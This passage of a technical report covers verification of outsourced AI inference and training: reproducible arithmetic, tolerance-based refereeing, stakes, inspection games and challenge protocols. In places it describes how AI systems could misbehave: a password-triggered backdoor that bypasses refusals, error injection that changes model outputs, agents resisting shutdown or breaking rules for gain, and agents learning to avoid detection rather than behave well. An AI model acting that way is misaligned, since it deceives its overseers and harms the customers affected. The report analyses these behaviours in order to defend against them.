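Refereed delegation assumes that all honest parties get exactly the same result. Floating-point arithmetic breaks this assumption, since GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. For example, if *a* = 100,000,000, *b* = −100,000,000 and *c* = 1 in the common 32-bit format, then (*a* + *b*) + *c* = 0 + 1 = 1. But *a* + (*b* + *c*) = 0, because this format can represent only multiples of 8 near 100 million, so *b* + *c* rounds back to −100,000,000.

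Two honest trainers with different hardware will soon have weights that differ in the last digits, so their hashes will not match. The search would then find the first operator at which the machines rounded differently. If the referee's hardware rounds the same way as one trainer's, the referee would wrongly conclude that the other trainer cheated.

### Fixing the order of operations

Gensyn addresses this with RepOps, a library of operators that always add numbers in the same order. In a matrix product, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in any order and in parallel, but adds up the products within each entry one after another. It also replaces functions such as exponentials, whose approximations vary between chips.

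The fixed order leaves part of the GPU idle. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with standard software using the same 32-bit numbers and measured how much longer each task took:

| Model and GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |
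| DistilBERT, 66 million weights, A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |

Running the job twice at least doubles the computation. With the roughly 60% overhead for the small Llama model on an A100, the two parties together use a little over three times the computation of one ordinary run. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times the original computation. FlashProve has since reduced this to between 70 and 95 times for inference, where refereed delegation now has a much smaller advantage. Both comparisons make RepOps look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the baseline uses 32-bit numbers, while most providers run models with 16-bit or smaller numbers, which are faster.

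Two machines can also get identical results by calculating with more digits than necessary and then rounding, a method Arun and colleagues attribute to Srivastava, Arora and Boneh. The machines will nearly always round to the same number. When a value is close to the point between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it rounded, and whoever repeats the calculation follows the record. This slows GPT-2 training by only 20% to 40%, but the records take up 18 MB per training step, and the method fails if the machines' errors reach the digits that remain after rounding.

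RepOps is now part of Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, a product that runs open models with up to 72 billion weights. REE gives the same results whether a model runs on one GPU or across several, which the 2025 version of RepOps could not ensure. Each run produces a receipt with hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and output. Anyone can check the receipt by re-running the whole request on their own hardware, instead of searching for one disputed step. Ortega, Decker and Boneville write in *Introducing REE* that a receipt "is not a lie detector", because it does not show that the prompt was truthful or that a benchmark was well designed.

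Identical results also require identical software. Gensyn warns that receipts from earlier versions may fail the current version's check. One update changed how some models split text into tokens, and another changed the attention calculation for texts over 256 tokens. The parties to a dispute must therefore agree on the exact version in advance. Gensyn has archived the test network where people trained models together. Its main network went live in April 2026, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, and the first application on it was a prediction market.

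### Accepting small differences

A referee can accept differences that rounding could explain, instead of forcing machines to agree. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025, *TAO*) built an inference system that does this and lets the provider use its usual GPU software. The settings it needs slow an 8-billion-weight model by only 0.3%.

The difficulty is deciding how large a difference to allow. For a sum of *n* numbers, numerical analysis gives a worst-case limit on the rounding error:

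error ≤ *γ* × (|*x*1| + … + |*x*n|), where *γ* = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)

Here *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. If a sum has 4,096 terms, each 1 or −1, the limit is about 1.0, as large as a single term. This limit covers the case where every rounding error has the same sign, which hardly ever happens. If the errors are independent, a statistical limit of about 0.06 holds with more than 99.9% probability.

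Even the statistical limit is far above the errors that occur in practice, so Yao and colleagues also measured those errors. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's output varied, and set the limits at three times the largest differences. For language models, these measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

In TAO, an answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time, so not every request has to run twice. Whether anyone checks depends on the rewards and penalties. A challenger re-runs the model and, if the results differ by more than the measured limits, starts a search like the one in Verde's second phase. With repeated halving, the search took 11 to 13 rounds in models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators, and the challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass. If the provider's output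 for the disputed operator is outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses. If it is within that limit but outside the measured one, a committee re-runs the operator and votes.

With this vote, a single honest challenger can still narrow a dispute to one operator, but a correct ruling in a subtle case requires most of the committee to be honest.

Tolerances can also let a cheating provider add small errors without being caught. Yao and colleagues attacked their own system by adding such errors throughout a forward pass to make the model choose a different answer. Under the strict worst-case limits, up to 59% of attempts succeeded on BERT-large, an older language model. The statistical limits stopped every attack on that model, but up to 2.4% still succeeded on the larger Qwen3-8B. The measured limits stopped every attack on both models and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs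 per model. This is good evidence that the measured limits stop this kind of attack, but a better attack may exist. The tests also covered only single forward passes. In a long training run, a cheating provider could add a small error at every step, as attackers did with proof-of-learning.

Another problem arises when two possible next tokens have almost the same score. A tolerable difference can then change which token is chosen, and with it the rest of the reply. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on a rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens. But two machines could still differ on whether a pair of scores is close enough for the rule to apply.

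Fixing the order of arithmetic operations suits training, where small differences add up over thousands of steps, and cases where people want to compare hashes. Tolerances work better for providers that have mixed hardware and can't accept a slowdown, but someone has to measure new limits whenever a new GPU or software version behaves differently.

### What one honest party guarantees

For exact results, the guarantee of refereed delegation is:

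If at least one party ran the specified program correctly, the referee accepts that party's output and can show that every party with a different output was wrong.

This assumes that the hash function is secure, the referee follows the rules, and the honest party keeps its records and answers in time. If no party is honest, the referee accepts a wrong result. Colluding parties can submit the same false output, so there is no dispute and the referee checks nothing. If they submit different false outputs, the referee rejects all but one.

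The choice of parties therefore matters a lot. Suppose a tenth of the providers in a large pool belong to one colluding group. If the customer picks providers at random, all of them will be colluders 1% of the time with two providers and 0.1% of the time with three. The risk is much higher if one company can register under many names.

Parties can also fail together without colluding. Arun and colleagues give the example of trainers that use the same data centre, where a single intruder could tamper with all of them. RepOps adds another shared risk. All parties and the referee run the same library, so a bug in it would give them all the same wrong number. Outsiders cannot fully inspect the current product for such bugs because parts of it are proprietary.

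As with OVIG, every party needs the model and the data, so the developer of a closed model would have to give its weights to a second company, perhaps a competitor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, which may justify the extra computation. Yao and colleagues suggest that authorised verifiers under contract or regulation could re-run closed models, but the developer would still have to trust them with the weights.

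### Which of two models is better

A trainer can follow a specification perfectly and still produce a poor model. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two competing provers to check the quality of models instead of the execution of a program. The verifier decides which of two models makes fewer errors on a given range of inputs. It can query the models but doesn't need to know how they work or how they were trained.

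Their example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction may require producing the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the verifier wants to do this as rarely as possible. If the models are so similar that they give different answers on only one input in a million, random testing would take a million tests on average to find the first difference.

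Only the inputs on which the models differ can show which is better, at least when every answer is simply right or wrong. The provers help the verifier draw a fair random sample of these inputs, and they do it with another search by halving. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the models differ on 38 of them:

1. Prover A states the number of differences in total and in each half of the inputs. If A falsely claims 40, at least one of its figures for the halves must also be false, or they would not add up to 40.
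2. Prover B points to a half with a false figure. A then has to split that half in two and state the figures again.
3. After ten rounds, A is defending a false claim about a single input. The verifier puts this input to both models and catches the lie.

The provers then swap roles. Once the verifier knows there are 38 differences, it draws a random number from 1 to 38, say 17, and asks for the 17th input on which the models differ. It checks the reply by having the provers count the differences before that input. This prevents either prover from filling the sample with inputs that favour one model.

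The provers also carry out the laboratory experiments for the sample and report the results. If they disagree on any result, the verifier repeats one disputed experiment, learns who lied and uses the other prover's results for the rest. The verifier therefore never needs to run more than one experiment, however large the sample.

If at least one prover is honest, the verifier will very probably choose a model whose error rate is at most (1 + *ε*) times that of the better one. With *ε* = 0.1, if the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chosen one is wrong on at most 1.1%. The required sample grows in proportion to 1 + 1/*ε*², which for *ε* = 0.1 means on the order of a hundred inputs. If some errors are worse than others, the best factor that Canetti and colleagues achieve is 3 + *ε*, so the chosen model can be three times as bad as the better one.

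This may require more computation than the provers can do. To count the differences, they generally have to try every possible input, and each additional bit doubles the number of inputs. There are more possible 300-bit inputs, which are shorter than 40 characters of text, than atoms in the observable universe. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this exponential growth, even if the provers can see the models' code, unless certain problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are actually easy.

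The work becomes manageable if the verifier also accepts a small fixed error. Suppose it allows 0.1 percentage points on top of the factor of 1.1. Ignoring constant factors, it then draws about 100,000 random inputs, and the provers run both models on all of them but carry out only about 100 experiments. The verifier still makes only one check itself. This version will miss differences rarer than the fixed error, and those differences could matter in medicine or finance.

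Unlike in Verde, the referee here judges how well a model matches reality. Two rival developers would be natural provers, since each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, although the verifier again learns nothing reliable if they collude. The method also needs a fact that the verifier can establish for itself when the provers disagree. A laboratory experiment can settle how two proteins interact, but no experiment or computation can settle whether an AI agent was reasonable to refuse a refund.

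## When deposits and penalties make honesty pay

Refereed delegation exposes a wrong result as long as one party did the work honestly. But a provider can often save money by cutting corners. A stake can make this unprofitable, because the provider loses it if someone shows that its claim is false. The incentive-secure version of proof-of-learning and OVIG's penalty rule both rely on this idea.

Suppose a provider gains *g* from a successful cheat, has a stake of *S* and gets caught with probability *p*. If it loses the stake when caught and keeps the gain otherwise, cheating does not pay on average when

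*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*

With a gain of $2 and a stake of $98, the two sides are equal at *p* = 2%, so catching slightly more than one cheat in fifty is enough. The necessary stake grows quickly as detection becomes less likely. It must exceed nine times the gain if *p* is 10% and 999 times if *p* is 0.1%, and no stake is large enough if *p* is zero.

The formula assumes that a provider who gets caught also loses the gain. Often nobody can take the gain back, as when a provider has already saved electricity by running a cheaper model. The condition then becomes *pS* > *g*, which requires a much larger stake when detection is likely. If a model's output settles a $10 million bet and audits catch 90% of false outputs, a stake of just over $1.1 million deters cheating, provided the audit finishes before the payout. If the cheat has already been paid and the money can't be recovered, the stake has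 to exceed $11.1 million.

### Why checkers stop checking

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but somebody has to do the checking. Let a check cost *F*, and let a checker who finds a cheat receive *R*. With *F* = 1 and *R* = 50, and the same gain and stake as before, the payoffs in dollars are:

| | Checker checks | Checker does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Provider cheats | provider −98, checker +49 | provider +2, checker 0 |
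| Provider is honest | provider 0, checker −1 | provider 0, checker 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the provider always cheats, the checker always checks, and the provider does better by being honest. Once the provider is honest, the checker saves the dollar and stops, and cheating pays again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its equilibrium, both sides act at random, with odds that leave the other side indifferent:

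- The checker checks with probability *g*/(*g* + *S*) = 2/100 = 2%. At this rate, the provider gains nothing on average by cheating.
- The provider cheats with probability *F*/*R* = 1/50 = 2%. At this rate, the expected reward just covers the cost of a check.

If *S* rises to $998, checkers check only 0.2% of the time, but providers still cheat 2% of the time, because that rate depends only on *F* and *R*. To reduce cheating, a scheme has to make checks cheaper or raise the reward. The reward cannot exceed the stake, or a provider could cheat on purpose, report itself from a second account and keep the difference. A larger stake therefore helps only by allowing a larger reward. With a stake of $98, the reward can be at most $98, which brings cheating down to about 1%.

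Cheating never quite disappears in this game. If nobody cheats, nobody gets paid for finding cheats, so checkers stop checking and cheating becomes safe. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, call this problem the verifier's dilemma. Cryptocurrencies face it because miners, who add new transactions to the ledger, are supposed to check each other's transactions without pay. Teutsch and Reitwießner link the dilemma to a July 2015 split in Bitcoin's ledger that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

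### Planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, which lets a blockchain outsource long computations, to address the problem of motivating people to check the results. They think it is unrealistic to expect that a large public system will always have an honest volunteer who checks everything for free. Paying people for each check does not help, because they can take the fee without checking. Paying them just for the errors they find works only if they expect to find some.

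TrueBit therefore creates errors. The protocol orders providers at random to submit a wrong answer, and for that task it pays for a wrong answer and penalises a correct one. A checker who reports the planted error wins a jackpot. If one task in 1,000 contains a planted error and a check costs $1, any jackpot above $1,000 makes it worth checking every task, even if no provider ever cheats. A jackpot just above that level costs a little over $1 per task on average, and TrueBit raises the money through a tax. Customers still pay for a full check of every task, but they now have a reason to believe that someone does it.

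The size of the jackpot creates problems, and Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of planted errors the system's "Achilles' heel". A provider could tell a friend that its error is planted. A checker could also report the same error from several accounts to collect several shares. TrueBit discourages this by shrinking the total payout as the number of challengers grows. Koch and Reitwießner point out in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) that checkers then find it very hard to predict whether taking part will pay. Checkers may respond by forming pools to share the risk. If pool members stop checking each other's answers, a wrong answer can go undetected.

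Koch and Reitwießner propose to drop the planted errors and jackpots. Their protocol picks at least two solvers at random from a pool of people who have put down deposits. All of them must submit an answer, so nobody can save work by staying silent, and if the answers differ, a search for the first wrong step decides who loses their deposit. To stop solvers from copying each other, each one also submits a proof of independent execution:

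1. The solver chooses a secret and hashes it together with a snapshot of the computer's state at every step. These hashes form a Merkle tree.
2. The solver submits the tree's root and a hash of its answer and secret, and opens one entry of the tree. The root determines which one.
3. Until the deadline for submissions has passed, anyone who can name the solver's secret receives half of the solver's deposit.
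4. The solvers then reveal their answers and secrets, and anyone can challenge an answer or an opened snapshot.

A lazy solver that wants someone else to do the work can hand over its secret, but this lets the other person take half its deposit. It can also obtain all the snapshots, but Koch and Reitwießner assume that this takes more resources than doing the computation. They conjecture that there is no other way, but have not proved it.

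An attacker who controls a sixth of the accounts gets both places on at most 2.8% of tasks. But if the attacker can see who else was picked, it can work honestly until it holds every place on a task, and cheat only on that one. The only defence left is an outside challenger, and outsiders have little reason to check when most answers are correct, which is the verifier's dilemma again. Koch and Reitwießner conclude that only experience could show which version works better.

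A network can also audit its auditors. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) examines a storage network whose members audit each other and earn a fixed reward for every audit they report as successful. That reward alone would encourage auditors to report success without looking, so the network inspects them on a blockchain and can slash the deposits of those who fail. It slashes deposits only on evidence, never by vote, so a dishonest majority cannot take the deposits of an honest minority.

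### Earnings as collateral

The inspection game arises because checkers decide whether each check is worthwhile. If a protocol instead fixes the audit rate *p* in advance and keeps to it even when nobody cheats, the provider knows *p*. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes such a protocol for a market where owners of idle GPUs run open models for strangers. The owners need almost no money up front because their unpaid earnings serve as the stake.

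1. Before a job starts, the server that hands out jobs signs a description of it. This includes a hash of the model's weights, the price, and the date of a future public random number.
2. The worker returns the answer. Both sides sign a receipt, which goes into a public log.
3. The random number appears only after this. Anyone can hash it together with the receipt to see whether the job has to be audited.
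4. An auditor re-runs the selected jobs. Each payment waits for a period such as seven days, and a worker caught cheating loses every payment still waiting.

A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 pending payments to lose. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating on a job gains at most the price of that job, and that an audit of a job where the worker cheated detects it 90% of the time. Auditing one job in 12,600 is then enough, or about one every six days. A worker who does only 200 jobs a day has a tenth as much to lose, so the rate has to be one in 1,260, which is still about one every six days. The number of audits therefore depends on the number of workers, not on how much they work. Lin and Zhang double that number for safety. New workers have no earnings to lose yet, so they go through 16 to 26 audits in their first days and put down a bond of about a ninth of one payment.

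The design depends heavily on how often audits wrongly accuse honest workers. Increasing unpaid earnings raises the loss for a cheat, but also for an honest worker whom an audit wrongly flags. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, honest workers lose a share *f*/*d* of their income, where *f* is the rate of false accusations and *d* is the rate at which audits recognise cheats. If *f* is 1% and *d* is 90%, they lose 1.1%. A longer waiting period or a larger network does not change this. If workers accept losing at most 1%, *f* has to be 0.9% or less with *d* still at 90%. OVIG's checks on training rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals, which would be too many. TAO's measured limits raised no false alarms in tests, so they would probably meet the requirement.

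### Penalties that wear off

Most staking schemes take only part of the stake when they detect cheating. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this can make cheating profitable even if the expected penalty exceeds the saving at the start. Suppose a provider has a stake of $1,000, audits cover 1% of answers, and each detected cheat costs 20% of the remaining stake. The expected penalty for a cheat is $2, so a provider that saves $1.99 by cheating should stay honest. But after the first detection the stake is $800 and the expected penalty is only $1.60, while the saving is still $1.99. Cheating is now profitable, and each further detection makes it more so.

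The stake needed to make constant cheating unprofitable depends on how long the provider expects to stay. It must be about 4% larger for a stay of about 20 rounds, and three times as large for 1,000 rounds. Shang and colleagues applied their model to three services that verify AI inference (EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn). All three passed the single-round test, but a provider that always cheated could still earn 1.5% to 8.2% more than an honest one. Taking the whole stake at the first detection would close the gap, but it would also make false accusations much more costly for honest providers, which may be why few schemes do it.

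These profits come from a model and simulations, and evidence from real systems is scarce. Allen and colleagues report that Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for Ethereum, already use deposits and disputes, but that this approach has not yet carried over to machine learning. Lin and Zhang describe BeeNet, a small live network that withholds earnings for seven days and re-runs some jobs. Most of what they know about it comes from the operator's documents. All 32 requests they sent it in October 2026 succeeded, and they report no case of a worker losing earnings. There seems to be no public record yet of an AI provider losing a stake over a wrong answer, which could mean that deterrence works or that nobody is checking.

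### Misconduct that the scheme cannot see or price

A stake affects only misconduct that someone can detect and trace to the right party. A provider that secretly stores prompts, for example, leaves no trace of this in its answers. Allen and colleagues mention slashing developers who fail to prove that they trained a model as a community had decided, but add that proofs of training fall far short of what this would require for the largest models. If an intruder tampers with a provider's server, an audit can show that the answer was wrong but not who changed it. Taking the provider's stake anyway gives providers a reason to secure their servers, but careful providers will then want higher prices to cover attacks they could not have prevented.

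The formula also needs an upper limit on what a worker can gain by cheating. Lin and Zhang use the price of the job, which holds if the worker cheats only to save computing costs. A worker who sells customers' prompts may earn far more, so Lin and Zhang propose sending outside workers only jobs whose customers have agreed to let strangers read them. That doesn't prevent bribes like the one to plant a backdoor in outsourced training, and no stake calculated from the price of computing will cover those.

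### Stakes that lose their value

A stake deters cheating only if it still has value when the penalty is due. When UST collapsed in 2022, a stake held in its companion currency LUNA would have lost nearly all its value within a week. In the earlier example, if the $98 stake falls to $9.80, checkers have to catch 17% of cheats instead of 2%.

The danger is greatest when a network requires stakes in its own token. The token's price depends on people trusting the network, so news of widespread cheating may push the price down before anyone pays a penalty. BeeNet avoids speculation by paying workers in credits they cannot trade. But credits deter only workers who have a use for them, and Lin and Zhang list how much workers actually value them among the things still to measure.

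Sharing a deposit causes a similar problem. Restaking lets people pledge money that already secures Ethereum as a stake for other services. Suppose a $100 deposit backs five services, each of which may take up to $50. If all five impose the full penalty, the claims come to $250, and the services receive $20 each on average. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) models these overlapping claims and allows for penalties that tend to occur together, as they could if many services run the same faulty program. A provider that has decided to cheat also has a reason to cheat on all five services at once, because it can lose the deposit only once.

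### Code that fails and penalties that people reverse

If the program that holds the stakes has a bug like the one in The DAO, attackers might withdraw the deposits or trigger penalties against honest providers. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that nobody can keep a challenge from reaching the blockchain in time. If someone could, a false answer would stand and the provider would keep its stake.

After the attack on The DAO, Ethereum's community changed the ledger's rules so that investors got their money back. This showed that a large enough group can undo what a program has done. A provider that expects similar help will fear a penalty less. If it sees a 50% chance that the community will reverse the penalty, the stake has to be twice as large to have the same effect. But ruling out reversal entirely would remove a protection for honest providers against bugs in the slashing code.

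### Reputation and new identities

Providers can also lose their reputation, which may be worth more than any stake. But this threat deters only providers who cannot easily start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that sell services and handle other people's money. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, gives such agents a public identity and a record of customer feedback, but it does not tie the identity to a person or company, and making a new one is cheap.

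In their model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business. In each period it either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money it handles and starts again with a poor reputation. A better reputation brings more future fees, but also more money to steal. With some of the paper's example values, an honest agent earns 6 cents per period for every dollar it handles, while a thief can take 70 cents at once. If each period's income is worth 10% less to the agent than the previous period's, all its future fees are worth 60 cents, less than it could steal, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. If income loses only 5% of its value per period, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes the agent less inclined to steal.

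A deposit can make honesty pay better than theft. If the agent must deposit 30 cents per dollar handled, theft brings in only 40 cents. Tying up the deposit at 3% per period costs the honest agent 0.9 cents, which leaves 5.1 cents of the fee, worth 51 cents over time at the 10% discount. The agent therefore now gains more by keeping its reputation than by stealing. These sums hold for reputations that change very slowly. Gatta and colleagues computed the full model and found that the simple pattern breaks down as reputations change faster.

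The penalty for misconduct also depends on how much reputation the agent keeps afterwards. In the simulations, theft generally paid in fewer situations when agents had to restart under a new identity than when they kept the old one with a damaged score. A marketplace that only adds one bad review to a long record may therefore deter misconduct less than one that closes the account.

Lin and Zhang's scheme depends less on lasting identities. An excluded worker can return under a new name at no cost, but it starts with no unpaid earnings and faces frequent audits. Since their condition holds for every job, a worker gains nothing on average by repeatedly changing its identity. The scheme works because an auditor can re-run a job. For a service whose quality only customers can judge, such as advice, reputation may be the only record.

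### Higher stakes, less effort

Stakes can also affect agents that never cheat. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in their model, raising the required stake never makes an honest agent work harder and may make it work less. An agent works harder to gain reputation and attract more business, but each additional dollar of business requires a larger deposit, and the cost of tying up that money reduces what the agent earns. In the example above, the stake reduces the net fee from 6 to 5.1 cents, which weakens the incentive by 15%.

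This result is theoretical and assumes that the agent would be honest anyway, that the cost of capital rises in proportion to the stake, and that the agent's record grows longer regardless of its score. But it matters for AI services because audits usually cover only part of what a customer wants. A provider can run the right model and still spend less on support or reliability without risking its stake. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the stake as low as deterrence allows, and add that the harm is smaller if the deposit earns interest.

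In the paper's model, a higher stake can also increase the temptation to cheat in some situations, because it makes honest work less profitable. Within the model's limits, which require the fee to exceed the cost of the stake, a higher stake never leads an honest agent to steal. The paper leaves open what happens when the fee does not exceed that cost, so demanding a very large stake as a precaution could backfire.

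### Who loses the money

A penalty deters whoever stands to lose the money, which may not be the party that decides how a service runs. With restaking, the deposit can come from investors who have no role in running the service. They can withdraw their support after a loss, but the provider may lose little immediately. The penalty doesn't necessarily compensate customers either. In Koch and Reitwießner's protocol, slashed deposits go to successful challengers or are destroyed, and none goes to the person who relied on a wrong answer.

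The gap is wider when an AI agent makes the decisions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that fines and similar penalties are hard to apply to AI agents because they do not value money by default. He adds that many of their failures come from incompetence. A customer service agent may misstate a company's refund policy because the question is unfamiliar, and no penalty would give it the right answer.

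One reply is that the penalty only has to fall on the operator. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds a month, customers successfully challenge 10% of these, and each successful challenge costs the operator $500, for a total of $5,000 a month. A second system that reviews refusals and prevents 80 of the 100 would save the operator $4,000 a month, so a profit-seeking operator will buy it if it costs less than that. The agent doesn't need to care about money, or even know that the penalty exists. The penalty can also lead the operator to train the agent better, which helps address Kolt's point about competence.

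Producers could train agents to take sanctions into account, but Kolt warns that this may backfire. An agent that values its own money could put its interests before those of the person it works for, and one that values its freedom might resist being shut down. This is a good argument against giving agents a financial self-interest. It has less force against training an agent to avoid costs to its operator, since the agent then has no money of its own to protect. An agent may also take a penalty into account simply because it would interfere with its task. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Such an agent would have reason to avoid a $50,000 fine, but it would weigh the fine against the expected profit and might break the rule if the likely gain were larger.

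A more basic weakness of training is that only detected violations are penalised, so an operator who trains an agent to reduce penalties rewards it equally for behaving well and for not getting caught. In the refund example, the agent could cut the operator's losses by refusing customers who seem unlikely to complain. To prevent this, the operator needs a better test of the agent's conduct than the outside check, such as having people review a random sample of all refusals. It has little financial reason to do so, because undetected violations cost it nothing.

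The reply also works only if the operator has enough to lose. A company with $1 million in assets has no more to fear from causing $1 billion of damage than from causing $1 million, unless the law can reach its owners or managers. Some agents may have no identifiable operator. Allen and colleagues consider agents that hold the keys to their own cryptocurrency accounts, and note that it is unclear whom the law could reach if no human directs their transactions. Such an agent could still forfeit a stake, which could limit what it can afford to do next. Whether the prospect of that loss would deter it depends on what its training has made it pursue.

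## Challenge games for claims that need judgement

A stake deters false claims only if someone can show that a claim is false. An auditor can show that a claim about a computation is false by re-running the job. Re-running cannot settle a claim such as "this model refuses prohibited requests", because the claim covers requests that nobody has sent yet. People may also disagree about which requests count as prohibited, or whether a vague answer is a refusal. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a challenger's refutation succeeds in a falsification game about such a claim.

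Earlier devices can still settle part of such a dispute. If a challenger presents a prompt and a harmful answer, the developer may reply that its model never gave that answer. A proof of inference can show whether it did. The judge then only has to decide whether the answer breaks the promise.

### The Operator protocol

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a falsification game for tasks of any kind, including those without a clear right answer. It works as follows:

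1. A customer publishes a task, which consists of a goal, input data, and constraints on how to do and check the work.
2. Providers who want the job, called solvers, each offer a bond. The network selects one solver and locks its bond.
3. The solver delivers a result with supporting evidence, and a challenge window opens.
4. If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final and the solver gets the bond back.
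5. A challenger who objects posts a bond and submits evidence of an error. The network picks one or more adjudicators, who commit to their votes before revealing them.
6. The ruling has its own challenge window. Anyone can dispute it by posting another bond, and new adjudicators then review it. This continues until a result or ruling gets through a window unchallenged.

Adjudicators also post bonds, and anyone who turns out to be wrong loses theirs. Shi and Joo suggest using the protocol to evaluate AI models, for example to test a claim that a model rejects prohibited content. The claimant would post a bond, and anyone who got the model to comply with a prohibited request could collect it, even after the model's release.

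The central condition is

*B* > *F*/*P*

where *B* is the bond, *F* is the cost of challenging and *P* is the estimated probability that the result contains an error. A challenger spends *F* and wins *B* with probability *P*, so challenging pays on average if *PB* is greater than *F*. If a challenge costs $50 and 1% of results are wrong, the bond has to exceed $5,000.

Shi and Joo apply the same condition to challengers and adjudicators. They conclude that correctness is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. Their argument assumes that all participants maximise their expected earnings and that, for every wrong result, at least one participant can find and demonstrate the error at finite cost.

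### What the condition leaves out

Cheating can still be profitable when the condition makes it profitable to challenge. Shi and Joo put the solver's expected loss from a wrong result at *P* × *B* and point out that this exceeds the cost of a challenge. But a solver deciding whether to cheat compares that loss with its potential gain, which is not in the formula. This objection and the following figures are not theirs. With a $50 challenge, a 1% error probability and a $6,000 bond, the condition holds and the expected loss is $60. This will not deter a solver that can win a $10,000 contract with a false safety claim.

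Even a solver that is certain to get caught comes out $4,000 ahead if it keeps the contract money, so cheating can pay even if *P* is the probability that an error exists and the chance of getting caught is much higher. Customers should therefore hold back payment until the challenge window has closed. They also have to set the bond according to the gain, as in the formula for stakes. If the chance of detection really is 1%, the bond must exceed $990,000 even when a solver that gets caught loses the contract money.

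The required bond also depends on the error rate it is supposed to reduce. It must exceed $5,000 at an error rate of 1% and $500,000 at 0.01%. With a fixed bond of $6,000, looking for errors stops being profitable once fewer than one result in 120 is wrong, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium, just as in the inspection game.

Competition between challengers raises the solver's required bond further. If five challengers each spend $50 examining the same result and only the fastest gets the reward, each has a fifth of the chance of winning it, and the solver's bond must exceed $25,000. Challengers may also have to post bonds of their own, and Shi and Joo note that someone who challenges without being sure of an error risks losing theirs. At an error rate of 1%, a challenger's bond of $1,000 adds $990 to the expected cost of a challenge, and the solver's bond has to rise to $104,000 even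 with a single challenger. Challengers can avoid this by checking first and posting a bond only after they find an error, but they still lose it if the adjudicators fail to recognise the error.

Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may ignore obscure tasks, and suggest paying some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit. This solves the circularity for as long as the funding lasts, because the amount of checking no longer depends on the error rate. But the funder has to make sure that the paid challengers actually investigate. TrueBit plants errors to address the same problem for computations. For a claim about refusals, the funder could secretly give challengers a model with a known weakness and see whether they find it. That would expose challengers who do nothing, though someone who finds an obvious weakness may still miss a subtle one.

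### Errors that are too expensive to find

Suppose a dishonest developer trains a model to refuse every prohibited request unless the prompt contains a secret password of 20 random letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10^35 such passwords, so even a clever challenger who can only send prompts has practically no chance of guessing the right one. Although the search is finite, no realistic bond would cover its cost.

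Shi and Joo say that deployments must accept only "tractably falsifiable" tasks, meaning tasks where people can find and show errors at reasonable cost. Challenges work best when a single example can refute the claim. For instance, a developer could specify a model version, 100 forbidden questions, a limit on the number of attempts and a guide for grading the answers. Challengers would then know what they had to show, and adjudicators would have less to argue about. But the claim would not cover any other questions, and even for the listed ones, surviving the challenge window would only mean that nobody refuted the claim in time.

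The restriction also excludes many of the uses that make the protocol attractive. One proposed application is choosing software tools for an AI agent, where a challenger may object that a tool is outdated or that a better one is missing. Such objections are often matters of opinion, as are claims that an AI agent handled its customers' complaints reasonably.

### Judges who can be overruled

Appeals can correct careless rulings if appealing is profitable. The text of *Operator* requires exposing an error to have positive expected value at every level of appeal, but its formula only requires the discounted sum over all levels to be positive. If a challenge is worth $100 at the first level and an appeal is worth −$20 at the second, the sum is positive, but nobody would pay to appeal a wrong first ruling. The condition therefore has to hold at each level separately.

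Appeals also change adjudicators' incentives. An adjudicator loses the bond only if a later panel disagrees, so the safest ruling is the one that the next panel is likely to support. That will usually be the correct ruling when the evidence is clear, but when the question is whether an agent acted reasonably, an adjudicator may do better by guessing what others will think than by judging the case. Shi and Joo propose publishing standards for interpreting tasks and following precedents, which would make rulings more consistent but not necessarily correct.

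They also want adjudicators to be diverse and independent, and suggest as a rule of thumb that more adjudicators make a deployment safer. This holds if the adjudicators make mistakes independently. If seven adjudicators each get a case wrong 20% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 3% of the time. If all seven copy the same AI model's answer, and it is wrong 20% of the time, the error rate stays at 20%. Larger panels can also increase the error rate. If a misleading argument has a 60% chance of convincing each adjudicator independently, it will convince a majority of seven 71% of the time.

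### Votes weighted by stake

The prediction market Polymarket has years of experience with this kind of adjudication. Its users trade shares that pay out if a given event happens, and somebody has to decide whether it did. Since 2022, Polymarket has left disputed cases to UMA, a blockchain-based service that Shi and Joo name as a forerunner of their protocol.

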